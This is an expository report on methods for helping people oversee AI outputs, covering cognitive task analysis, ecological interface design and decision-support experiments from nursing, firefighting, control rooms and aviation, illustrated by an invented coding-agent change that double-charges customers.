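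Militello suggested that electronic charts should plot changes over time and highlight values outside the expected range. The interviews support plotting changes well. Highlighting is more doubtful, because almost every early sign appears at some point in an infant's stay and the nurses relied on combinations of signs. Highlighting each abnormal value would produce many false alarms, and false alarms taught radiologists to dismiss the marks on mammograms. A chart showing the gut signs and the infection signs on one timeline would be closer to what the nurses did.

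Militello had expected the less experienced nurses to assess infants differently, but found few differences. All five had at least two years in nursing, which may be long enough to learn the strategies. The study also did not compare the cues with the records of infants who showed the same signs and stayed well, so it describes what nurses attend to but does not establish how well each sign predicts the disease.

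### Applied cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method requires a skilled interviewer and a lot of coding. In the mid-1990s the US Navy paid Klein's company to develop a method that course designers could learn in a day. Militello and Hutton presented it to practitioners in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)* (1998). *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) gives a fuller account, with three interviews and a table for combining them.

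The task diagram comes first. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which take the most skill. A payments engineer might list reading the summary, finding the risky parts, working out what could go wrong, checking the tests and deciding, and say that finding the risky parts and working out what could go wrong take the most skill. The diagram is deliberately shallow, and its purpose is to keep the interviewer from spending an hour on the easy steps in later interviews.

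In the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for a real example of each kind of skill that research has found in experts. These skills include noticing what others miss, spotting that something expected has not happened, keeping track of the whole situation, and knowing when equipment is misleading. For each example, the interviewer asks which cues and strategies the expert used and why a beginner would find it hard. One fire commander described searching a smoke-filled building for victims by sound. The commander and a partner stop, hold their breath and listen, whereas beginners mistake their own breathing for someone else's. The question about misleading equipment clearly suits reviewers of AI outputs, who might be asked when a confidently worded summary or a column of passed tests last misled them.

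In the simulation interview, the expert works through a difficult scenario. The expert names the main events and decisions, and for each one says what they would do, what they think is happening, which cues led them to think so, and what mistakes a beginner would make. Militello and colleagues found that realism mattered surprisingly little, and a page of text could be enough. The method suits reviewers of AI outputs well, because the interviewer can give them a real output with a known fault. Several reviewers can work on the same output, which shows where they disagree, and none of them has to recall a past incident.

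The interviewer then combines the answers in a cognitive demands table. Its usual columns are the difficult judgement, why it is difficult, common errors, and the cues and strategies experts use, but Militello and colleagues encourage people to change the columns to suit the project. The table below covers the invented payment change and adds a column for the assistance each row implies.

| Difficult judgement | Why it is difficult | Common error | Cue an expert uses | Assistance implied |
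|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 600 changed lines to read closely | The list follows file names, and most changes are harmless | Reading from the top and tiring before the payment file | Calls to outside companies, and database writes that have moved | Group the changes around each outside call |
| Whether a retry can charge the customer twice | The retry rule is in another team's code | Checking that the service still saves the identifier, but not when | Whether it saves the identifier before it calls the processor | Show the old and new order side by side, with the retry time marked |
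| What the passed tests prove | A list of passes doesn't mention cases that nobody tried | Taking the passes as evidence about retries | Whether any test sends a second request before the first has finished | List the request timings that the tests covered |
| Whether the agent's reason justifies the new order | The reason is true: the reference number exists only after the charge | Accepting the order along with the reason | Whether the service could save the identifier first and add the number later | Let the reviewer request a version that keeps the early save |

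All four rows describe the same fault, but each would lead to a different tool. The third row also shows how assistance can inform a judgement without making it. If a list of timings contains no overlapping requests, the reviewer still has to decide whether that gap matters. Such a list would be just as useful for a timing-dependent fault in refunds.

The step from the fourth column to the fifth is less secure than it looks, because a cognitive demands table can identify what needs checking but can't settle whether a person should check it. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's own judgements and applied it to new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people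 weigh the same evidence differently from one occasion to the next. An expert may therefore apply a sound cue inconsistently. If so, the cue in the second row might be more useful as an automatic check on every change than as a display that a tired reviewer has to interpret.

### People who oversee AI

Much of this experience comes from people who do a job themselves, which is different work from overseeing an AI system that does it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in their framework, *Keeping an Eye on AI*. When software helps radiologists find bleeding in brain scans, for example, one radiologist reads the scan and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues say that the conditions for effective oversight are still not understood. They also point out that several people often share oversight, such as a person who checks single outputs and a developer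 who watches for gradual decline. An analyst who interviews only the person checking outputs may blame them for a failure that began with the developer.

An early attempt to study the overseer's side comes from medical informatics. In *Using cognitive task analysis to facilitate the integration of decision support systems*, Baxter describes preparations for FLORENCE, an expert system to advise neonatal staff on ventilator settings. The researchers first studied how the unit worked, then used the critical decision method to find what in the local routine would make staff accept or reject the system's advice. They did this while the system was still in development, which is the right time.

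Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, studied overseers of a language model directly. They ran four workshops, each with three people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. The model had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, and participants had 20 minutes to check its grades, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed an interface on paper.

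Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, but they soon found they could not finish. One participant knew the job was to oversee the AI but slid back into old grading habits because the answers looked like an ordinary exam. Later, participants considered checking only some of the answers. Some wanted to check those given zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be worst. Others wanted to protect students who would fail because of a grading mistake, and some proposed choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

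The participants asked for confidence scores, explanations, highlighting of the words that determined a grade, and ways to sort and filter answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting each grade because it would encourage people to regrade everything.

The participants' behavior is more informative than their requests. Choosing which answers to check because they are fun is a failure in how overseers look for errors. One participant, who had concentrated on answers with full marks, felt bad about taking points away because the students would have kept them if nobody had intervened. That feeling could keep an overseer from correcting an error after finding it, and none of the requested explanations would address it. Some requests could do harm. One participant wanted to start with the grades in which the AI had least confidence, which would work well unless the AI was confidently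 wrong. Faas and colleagues note that an AI with a human-like manner may be easier to relate to but may increase bias.

The workshops collected diagrams, mock-ups and recordings, but did not measure how many grading errors people caught with or without the features they wanted. The participants were expert graders, but none had much experience of AI-supported grading, so they were new to overseeing it. This will be common wherever AI has only recently taken over a task. When an interviewer asks such people which cues an expert overseer would use, they may describe the cues they use to grade.

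### How far to trust the interviews

Militello and colleagues tested their own method, with sobering results. They recruited 23 graduate students with no background in task analysis and gave each a two-hour introduction to expertise and the cognitive demands table. Eleven then spent six hours learning the method's three interviews, while the rest prepared whatever questions they liked. Each student led one interview with an experienced fire commander or a naval electronic-warfare technician, watched another, and wrote training materials from the two.

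The students who had learned the method did well on most measures. About 93% of the entries in their tables concerned thinking and judgement rather than facts or routine actions, and specialists estimated that at least 90% of the information was something only experienced people would know. A specialist rated 92% of their learning objectives for firefighters as accurate. The figure for electronic warfare was 54%, partly because the students had misused technical terms. An interviewer who can't read code should expect similarly low accuracy when interviewing code reviewers.

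However, the students who had made up their own questions did about as well. The groups were small and varied a lot, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Students trained in the method were more confident, rating their ability to lead an interview at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the others. Both groups had learned about the table beforehand, and Militello and colleagues suspect that some in the second group used it to plan their questions. Knowing to look for difficult judgements, cues and errors probably helps, and the particular interviews probably add less. That would be good news for organisations with small budgets, but it would leave a fairly weak case for the full method.

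The researchers also wanted to know whether different students had found the same things, but they gave up on a formal comparison because they could not decide what counted as the same. For example, one student might write "look of the smoke" and another "color and movement of smoke". Informally, they saw that most students' lists were not identical. Even the specialists who rated the electronic-warfare materials gave matching ratings of importance to only 34% of the proposed changes to the training manual, apparently because they had served on different types of ship.

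Militello and colleagues recommend interviewing three to five experts. How much could so few people overlook? If a difficulty affects a proportion p of reviewers, and an affected reviewer mentions it with probability r, the chance that it comes up at least once in n interviews is

1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

If a difficulty affects 30% of reviewers, five interviews have an 83% chance of finding it when everyone affected mentions it, and a 56% chance when only half of them do. Five interviews are therefore a reasonable way to collect common difficulties, but they do little to rule out others. A difficulty that none of the five mentions could still affect as many as 45% of reviewers, even if everyone affected would mention it.

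r may be low for several reasons. People forget, and a person who knows how an incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were. Experts may also leave out steps they no longer notice taking. People also prefer to keep some things to themselves. Hoffman observes that practitioners in complex workplaces all have ways of working that depart from what their employers tell them to do. Reviewers who approve changes without reading them are unlikely to tell this to an interviewer their manager has hired, so interviews will tend to understate failures of effort.

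Choosing the right people to interview is also difficult. Researchers commonly ask colleagues or managers who the experts are. Kahneman and Klein agree that intuition deserves trust only if the work has regularities to learn and the person has had an adequate chance to learn them, and they warn that feeling confident is not a reliable sign of being right. A fire commander sees within minutes whether a decision was right, but someone who approves an agent's code may never find out. After three years, that reviewer may be faster and more confident but no better at catching faults.

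One partial remedy is to have a larger group check what individuals say. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) combined critical decision interviews about recognising sepsis with a Delphi study, in which a panel of sepsis leaders worked towards agreement on what nursing students should learn and how. A panel can filter out one person's eccentricities, but it could also filter out useful details that only one person reports, such as the forecaster's tenth floor.

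### Checking the findings with numbers

Interviews suggest where reviewers might fail, but measuring how often they do requires a test. The most direct test is to plant errors and see who catches them. Gregg (2015), in *Nurses' Problem Detection of Infection Risk*, gave nurses written cases with zero, one, or three risk factors for a hospital infection, and put some nurses under time pressure. Gregg measured separately whether the nurses sensed that something was wrong and whether they could say what it was. Without time pressure, a single risk factor was enough to raise concern. Experienced nurses were more likely to name the problem correctly once they had seen all the information. Sensing a problem and identifying it sometimes happened together, but they were distinct, so an aid could improve one without improving the other.

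A company could do the same with the payment change by placing it among ordinary changes and logging what reviewers open. Suppose that, out of 60 reviewers, 36 open the part of the file with the moved write, 14 of those raise the question of retries, 12 of the 14 conclude the problem is real, and 11 reject the change. The pass rates are 60% for looking, 39% for recognition, 86% for judgement and 92% for action, so recognition looks like the weakest stage. But the 95% margins are wide, at roughly 48 to 72% for looking and 23 to 55% for recognition. Sixty reviewers are barely enough to tell which of these two stages is weaker, and five interviews would be far too few.

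Logs are also biased, because a person can open a file without reading it. The log then shows that they looked, and the analyst wrongly concludes that they saw the error but failed to recognise it. An eye tracker gives better evidence of what they looked at, although, as in radiology, looking at something does not prove that they noticed it. Asking reviewers to think aloud as they work captures some of what they notice before they forget it. But talking may well make them review more carefully than usual, and experts may never put into words a pattern they recognise instantly. Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

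These methods work best together, with planted errors first. The interviewer can then choose people by their results instead of their reputation, and can talk to some who caught the fault and some who missed it while both still remember the change. The logs provide a timeline that doesn't depend on memory. A second round of planted errors, with and without the new tool, then tests whether the interviews identified the right difficulty.

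A single study takes a moderate amount of time. In the test by Militello and colleagues, the eleven students who learned the full method each spent 8 hours in training, up to 6 in interviews and 4 on analysis, about 18 in all. Five experts at three hours each add another 15. Repeating the study takes more time than that, and it has to be repeated because the AI under review changes. The trained models that Wen and colleagues studied made fewer of the slips that evaluators habitually looked for, and an expert's cues for spotting a bad program could go out of date in the same way with the next release. For example, a reviewer who has learned that one model's invented functions tend to have odd names will need a new cue when the model improves. Cues about the work itself should last longer. As long as the website retries, the payment service will have to save its identifier before it calls the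 processor.

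## Ecological interface design: showing the constraints an output must satisfy

Ecological interface design starts from rules that hold whichever model did the work, such as the rule that a customer pays once for each order. The designer first works out what must be true whenever the system is working properly, then draws a display that shows when it stops being true. Cognitive task analysis, by contrast, starts from what skilled people notice. Vicente and Rasmussen developed ecological interface design for control rooms, such as those of nuclear power plants, and set out its theory in *Ecological interface design* (1992). The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James Gibson's work on how people and animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

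Two years earlier, *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) had explained the problem with an absurd example, in which someone ties their shoes by typing commands to a pair of robotic arms. They can't see the shoe, but 15 meters show the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe itself. The meters are accurate, but it would be very hard to tell from them that a lace had snapped. Vicente and Rasmussen thought control rooms with one indicator for each sensor were much like this. A list of six hundred changed lines is similar, because it is accurate but leaves the reviewer to work out what the changes do together.

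### Five levels, from purpose to parts

The designer finds the constraints by describing the system on five levels, called the abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen's worked example was DURESS, a simulated water-heating plant. The operator sets six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40°C and the other at 20°C while each supplies the water its users demand. The table compares DURESS with the invented payment service.

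| Level | DURESS | Payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply enough water at the right temperatures | Charge each customer correctly |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | For each order, money charged minus money refunded equals money owed |
| Generalised function | Adding, heating, storing and removing water | Taking payments, recognising repeated requests, keeping records, giving refunds |
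| Physical function | Valves, pumps, heaters and tanks | The website with its ten-second retry, the payment service, its database, the card processor |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like | Lines of code and the order in which they run |

Each level describes the whole system. Moving down a level shows how the system does something, and moving up shows why. The old code saved the purchase identifier early so that the service could recognise a repeated request and charge for each order only once. The coding agent moved the line that did this to serve a different function, keeping records. A reviewer who reads the changed lines sees only the bottom row of the table and has to supply the four rows above from memory.

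The hierarchy contains no steps to follow. Designers had usually studied how operators carried out each task and built the display around that sequence. Vicente and Rasmussen objected that such a display supports one way of working, may get in the way of others, and doesn't help in situations the designer didn't consider. Similarly, a display built on reviewers' habits won't show retries if none of the reviewers thinks of them.

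This is why the method can help with errors that nobody foresaw. The designer has to list what must stay true, which is a much shorter list than the ways it could go wrong. A leaking tank, a stuck valve and a faulty sensor all upset the balance between water flowing in, water flowing out and water remaining. In the payment service, a retry, a currency conversion mistake and a duplicate refund would all upset the balance between charges and orders. The tool that sends two overlapping requests would catch only the retry.

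The analysis still depends partly on people, though. Analysts usually build the hierarchy from manuals and interviews with experts, so it may omit a constraint that appears in neither.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

The design of the display depends on Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly with little conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue prompts a familiar action. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and tiring but necessary when the situation is new.

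A reviewer who approves a change because the tests passed is following a rule that usually works but fails on the payment change, whose tests never cover a retry. An engineer who wonders what would happen if the processor took twelve seconds is reasoning from knowledge of how the system works. Rasmussen and Vicente argued in *Coping with human errors through system design* that errors often come from interference between the rules and mental models people have learned, and are not random events that better training can remove. A display should therefore help people recover from errors as well as avoid them.

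The 1992 paper by Vicente and Rasmussen gave the method two goals. A display should not force people into more demanding thinking than the task requires, and it should support all three kinds of behaviour. Three design principles follow, each aimed mainly at one of them:

1. For knowledge-based behaviour, take the content and structure of the display from the abstraction hierarchy, so that people have a correct model of the system in front of them when they need to reason.
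2. For rule-based behaviour, turn the constraints into shapes, so that the cue people respond to is the state of the constraint itself.
3. For skill-based behaviour, let people act directly on the display, for example by dragging a valve to a new setting instead of typing a command.

DURESS shows how the second principle works. The volume of water in a tank changes according to

rate of change of volume = (inflow − outflow) / density,

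with the flows measured by mass. The display draws the inflow as a bar along the top and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, and joins their ends with a line. If the line is vertical, the water level should stay where it is. If the bottom bar is longer, the shape looks like a funnel emptying, and the level should fall.

Suppose 8 kilograms of water flow into the tank each second and 5 flow out, but the level doesn't move. The slope of the line shows that the tank should be gaining about 3 kilograms a second, so either a sensor is wrong or that much water is leaving by a route that no sensor measures. On a plain diagram of the pipes, the operator would see open valves, running pumps and a steady level, none of which looks alarming.

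A second drawing links volume, energy and temperature. When a tank is unexpectedly cold, the operator can see whether the amount of water or the amount of energy has changed, and then look only at the parts that affect that amount. In doing so, the operator works down the hierarchy from an unmet purpose to a component.

Other displays made by this method don't have to contain funnels. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), by a contributor to the method, shows four interfaces with no common form. It describes the method as a way to explore a kind of work in the hope of finding a good representation.

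### The payment change on a balance display

For the payment service, the obvious row of the hierarchy to draw is the second. In one example, an order is for £40 and the processor needs twelve seconds to reply.

| Seconds | Event | Total charged, old code | Total charged, new code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Website sends the request and the service calls the processor | £0 | £0 |
| 10 | Website sends the request again | £0 | £0 |
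| 12 | Processor confirms the first charge | £40 | £40 |
| 22 | Processor confirms a second charge, which only the new code requested | £40 | £80 |

A display with one bar for the money owed and another for the money charged would show the second bar growing to twice the length of the first, so the reviewer could spot the fault without having thought of retries. In the list of changed lines, the same fault appears as a database write moved from before the processor call to after it.

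This is harder for code than for a power plant, because an operator watches a plant that is already running, while a reviewer has to judge the code before it goes live. Somebody therefore has to run the code on cases that trigger the fault. The agent's tests wouldn't trigger it, so the two bars would stay level. The company could instead replay last month's orders through the new code, with a simulated processor that replies as slowly as the real one did. If there were 100,000 orders and 50 of the replies took more than ten seconds, the new code would make 100,050 charges. That difference would be too small to see in the two bars, so the display should plot the difference itself, or only the orders that fail to balance.

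Following the third principle, the interface could include a control for the processor's reply time. As the reviewer drags it from one second towards thirty, the gap opens just after ten. The reviewer can then look into what happens at ten seconds and find the retry rule in the other team's code.

The display would not reveal a fault that leaves the balance intact. If the agent's change also wrote customers' card numbers into a log file, every order would still match its charge. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged this limit, writing "You have to trust the designer." In their shoe example, the tension of the lace would help to diagnose a break, but no meter shows it because the designer didn't think it relevant. They also held that designers can and should decide by analysis what a display shows, and that experiments are for choosing its visual form. That seems too confident for AI outputs.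 Designers can discover a missing constraint with little effort by planting faults and seeing which ones leave the display unchanged.

A person needs to look at the balance because a mismatch doesn't always mean a fault. Customers pay deposits, split a bill between two cards and get part of their money back, and a new feature may change what counts as owed. Someone then has to decide whether the code or the rule is wrong. If a mismatch always meant a fault, it would probably be better for software to automatically block any change that upsets the balance.

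### What the experiments found

In *Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design*, Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita (1995) claimed that an interface should support problem solving by showing both what a system's parts are physically doing and what functions they serve. The DURESS experiments tested this claim. The longest, reported in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, lasted six months. One group controlled a version of the simulation through a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, and the other used an ecological display. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults, then switched displays at the end. Overall, people using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. Individuals differed substantially,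 but novelty alone is unlikely to explain an advantage measured over six months.

The ecological display for DURESS rearranges the information in the plain diagram but also adds flow rates and energy balances, so comparing the two can't show whether people benefited from the shapes or just from having more data. A 2000 experiment by Catherine Burns, summarised in *Ecological interface design* by Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), helps separate these explanations. Burns varied how closely a power-plant display brought related items together. The most integrated version gave the fastest and most accurate diagnosis, even though it contained no more data than the others. However, a less integrated version gave the fastest detection, so the best display for noticing a problem may not be the best one for diagnosing it.

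Burns's experiment used students, but *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested professionals. Six licensed crews from a nuclear power plant worked for three days in a full-scale simulator of their own type of plant. They used three displays: a computer version of the original wall panels, an improved version with some added graphics, and an ecological display of the turbine side. With each display, a crew faced one scenario covered by the plant's procedures and one that was not. An expert scored the turbine operators against solutions written in advance, first in the five to ten minutes before any alarm sounded and then in the half-hour or so afterwards.

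The ecological display gave a marked advantage in only one of the four conditions, when operators were watching for an event that no procedure covered, before any alarm had sounded. This interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. After the alarm, the displays made little difference even in the unfamiliar scenarios, where the theory predicts one. The average for each display in each condition is based on six scores, one per crew, and the expert could presumably see which display was in use.

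*Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (2007), which seems to report on the same experiment, found a similar pattern in operators' understanding of the plant's state. The ecological display helped in events the plant was not designed for, but not in events covered by procedures. The paper recommends adding displays built around specific tasks for the events that procedures cover.

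The display helped in the condition most relevant to a code reviewer, because nobody has raised an alarm about the payment change, the tests have passed, and the fault isn't on any checklist. But a turbine operator spends hours with one plant, and the crews had about seven hours of training, so reviewers who move between unrelated pieces of software would know each display less well.

### Judging a machine's advice

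The experiment by Borst and colleagues more closely resembles reviewing AI outputs, because participants judged an automated system's advice, some of which was wrong. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology supervised simulated air traffic. Every so often the system proposed a new course for an aircraft. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject the proposal, and the system would carry it out if they did nothing.

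All participants had an ecological display, which showed forbidden zones, the combinations of speed and direction that would bring the chosen aircraft too close to another. For eight participants, the software could also highlight which aircraft caused each zone. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. The display then drew that aircraft's zone in the wrong place, and three of the system's four proposals were wrong. To find the fault, a participant had to notice that the zone didn't line up with the aircraft's position on radar.

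Participants with the highlighting diagnosed the fault more often in the more complex traffic (p = 0.046), but the difference was not significant in the simpler traffic. The highlighting did not significantly change how often participants rejected wrong proposals, and both groups accepted many of them. The display therefore improved the recognition stage of review in the more complex traffic, but did not clearly improve the action stage.

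Borst and colleagues trace part of this to the rules of the simulation. Participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had made a proposal about it, so many clicked "accept" to get control and then did what they wanted. They also suggest that a deeper cause may be the display itself, because showing every safe course makes people more likely to disagree with any single proposal, including a good one. The equivalent in software would be a reviewer who understands the payment service so well that they rewrite the agent's change instead of judging it.

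The evidence for better diagnosis is thin. Each group had only eight people, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers tested enough measures that one could reach p = 0.046 by chance. Everyone had the ecological display, so the experiment also can't show whether that display is better than an ordinary radar screen.

However, only three participants used the highlighting in the way the designers thought most efficient, starting from a forbidden zone near the proposed course and working down to the aircraft causing it. Two of those three rejected most of the wrong proposals. This suggests that reviewers may need to learn how to move through the levels as well as what they contain.

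Vicente and Rasmussen hoped that such displays would also teach people how a system works. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, 16 students learned either with an ecological display or through instruction, then used a conventional radar display, and the two groups' overall performance did not differ significantly. Those who had learned with the ecological display seemed to reflect more and act later, and occasionally solved a new kind of conflict. This small test gives a company little reason to expect its reviewers to keep much of the benefit after the display is removed.

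These results are also hard to combine. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed the applications published since 1992 and found that they varied in how they used the framework. The success of one "ecological" display is therefore only moderate evidence that another will work. In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) predicted that the "ecological" label would become redundant and that designers would come to focus on supporting productive thinking.

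### Proposals for AI agents

*Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) points out that an agent's interface has two users, the agent that operates it and the person who oversees what the agent does. A graphical screen that suits people can be hard for an agent to read, and a programming interface that suits an agent can be hard for people to understand. The paper presents text terminals as a case study in serving both, because the agent's output consists of commands that a person can also read.

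A terminal keeps the agent's actions visible, which helps with availability, the first stage of review. But commands are near the bottom of the abstraction hierarchy. In the payment example, the reviewer would see the agent edit a file and run the tests, but would still have to infer what happens to the customer's money.

*A Decade in a Day* (2026) proposes that interfaces for agents that operate desktop software should have a property it calls observability. The interface shows the result of a change at the same level at which the agent made it, so that the agent can verify it. That is sensible for checking whether an edit went through. Ecological design would show the higher levels as well, because an agent that changes lines of code and then inspects those lines can confirm that it made the edit it intended and still miss an error such as a double charge.

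These are design ideas for agents, and the payment display's advantage is a prediction from the older control-room experiments. To test whether a constraint display helps people catch an agent's mistakes, researchers would have to plant faults and compare reviewers with and without the display, as they did in the control rooms.

### Outputs with nothing to conserve

Much of what people ask of AI, such as advice, an argument or a summary of research, has no equivalent of conservation of mass. *The Ecological Approach to Interface Design in Intentional Domains* (Wong, 1997) addressed a form of this problem long before language models. In an intentional domain, people's purposes and rules govern the work more than physical laws do. In payments, for example, no law of nature prevents a company from charging a customer twice, but the company's own rule forbids it. This suggests that ecological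 interface design needs dependable constraints, which don't have to be physical.

A research summary has a few such constraints. Suppose an AI system summarises a drug trial in which 121 people received the drug and 119 a placebo, and reports results for 118 and 109 of them. A display that drew the two groups as streams would show the placebo stream narrowing more, because the placebo group lost ten people and the drug group lost three. The reviewer might then ask why so many people on the placebo left, which could matter a lot for the conclusion.

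But the most important constraint on a summary is that no claim should be stronger than its evidence, and a conclusion could break that constraint even if all the numbers add up. A display can put each claim next to the passage that supports it, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for it. If the display also colours each claim by an AI's rating of how well the passage supports it, it becomes verdict assistance. The objection is therefore largely right for advice and argument. Displays can show which parts of an output have to agree with one another, but reviewers still have to do most of the judging themselves.

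### Bad data, high costs and rare faults

Another long-standing worry is that people will keep trusting a persuasive display when the data behind it are wrong. Borst and colleagues trace this worry to the 1992 paper and Vicente's 2002 review, among others, but report that experiments with faulty sensors have mostly been reassuring. In a 2004 experiment, Reising and Sanderson found that people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display that had a full set of sensors. With spare sensors, a false reading conflicts with the others and upsets a balance that people can see.

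That protection works only if the readings are independent. If the software calculates a tank's outflow from its inflow and level, the balance will always hold, because the calculation assumes it. The payment display has the same weakness. Suppose the service's database keeps one record for each purchase identifier, and the second charge overwrites the first. A display that counts charges from this database would show one charge for one order, while the processor's records showed two. The display should therefore take orders from the website and charges from the processor, and use nothing the agent wrote for either. The simulated processor should also sometimes reply slowly, because one that always replied within a second would hide the fault.

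The analysis also takes a lot of work. Vicente and Rasmussen said that their principles were no "design cookbook", because every kind of work needs its own solution. The nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method when Lau and colleagues wrote, more than fifteen years after it appeared, and their own displays covered only part of the plant. The effort is worthwhile when many outputs have to satisfy the same constraints. Several generations of coding agents may make thousands of changes to a payment service, and one hierarchy could serve for all of them with occasional repairs. But a reviewer could check a one-off report on an unfamiliar subject in less time than it takes to build a hierarchy for it. A language model could reduce this work by drafting the hierarchy, but the reviewer would then have to trust another model.

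Finally, ecological displays seem to help mainly with complex or unfamiliar faults. This limit is acceptable in itself because tests and checklists already catch many familiar faults, but it makes the benefits hard to demonstrate. A trial on ordinary faults could show no difference even if the display would have prevented the year's one expensive failure. A company whose reviewers mostly miss ordinary slips would do better to spend the money on tests.

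## Information, recommendation or critique: what decision-support experiments found

An ecological display shows people the state of a system and leaves them to decide what to do. Many aids that engineers built for cockpits and clinics in the 1980s and 1990s also recommended an action. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have compared the two kinds of aid in experiments. They have also tested a third arrangement, in which the person works first and the machine then critiques the work.

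### Four stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale. At one end the person does everything, and at the other the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. The scale has a single dimension, so more automation always means less human control. It has no good place for a tool that gathers and organises all the evidence but recommends nothing.

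*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) kept the idea of levels but applied it separately to four stages of work. The table shows what a tool might do at each stage for the payment change.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Fetch the ten-second retry rule from the other team's code |
| Information analysis | Work out what happens when a retry arrives during a slow charge |
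| Decision selection | Recommend rejecting the change |
| Action implementation | Block the change |

A tool can do all of the work at one stage and none at another. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage deliberately, because automation changes people's work as well as taking over some of it. They thought designers could automate the first two stages heavily if the machine was reliable, but should be more careful with decisions where mistakes would have serious consequences.

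In these terms, verdict assistance automates decision selection, while most tools that target a bottleneck automate acquisition or analysis. In practice, the line between analysis and decision is blurred.

### Status and command displays for icing

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the remedies are close to opposite. The pilot responds to a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and to a tail stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps. Tail stalls are much rarer, and a pilot who mistakes one for a wing stall will make matters worse.

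In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing condition, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aid was accurate on some approaches and inaccurate on others, and the researchers also varied how familiar the icing was.

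Both the status display and the command display helped pilots handle icing better when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those who had no aid. The harm was especially large with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

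One plausible mechanism is that a pilot can compare a status report with the aircraft's behaviour. If the display shows the ice on the wings but the controls don't feel consistent with that, the pilot has reason to doubt the display. A pilot told to add power must work out which diagnosis the command is based on before making that comparison, and has little time to do so on an approach to landing.

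The status display still did harm when it was wrong. It too gave the machine's judgement, in this case about where the ice was. A tool that fetched an outdated copy of the retry rule for code reviewers would mislead them in the same way, even without recommending anything. The experiment had nine pilots in each group, so it is better evidence that commands are riskier than of how much riskier they are.

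### A suggestion at the start of flight planning

Storms often force airline pilots to change their route in flight. In the early 1990s Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton built a computer system to help pilots do this, which they describe in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. They based it on a cognitive task analysis of five airline crews. The system showed the weather and the possible routes on a map and calculated the fuel and time each route would take.

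In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a flight-planning system on 30 airline pilots, who had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes, point by point, and the computer filled in details such as altitude and fuel. Another ten could sketch routes or ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. For the last ten, the computer also suggested a route as soon as each problem began. All 30 worked through the same four storms in the same order.

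The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, for the second and fourth storms, went round the same side as that route.

| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Best | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
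| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Quickest, with some risk | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the Oakland flight, the computer's suggestions were correct, and pilots without them did worse. Four of the ten sketchers went south of the storm, where headwinds added eight minutes and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three of the sketchers never opened the map of winds. In the terms used for reviewers, those three failed at the looking stage, even though the information was one click away.

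The Cheyenne flight tested how pilots responded to a poor suggestion from the computer. The computer treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically shown this route chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe this as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. With only ten pilots in each group, however, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.3).

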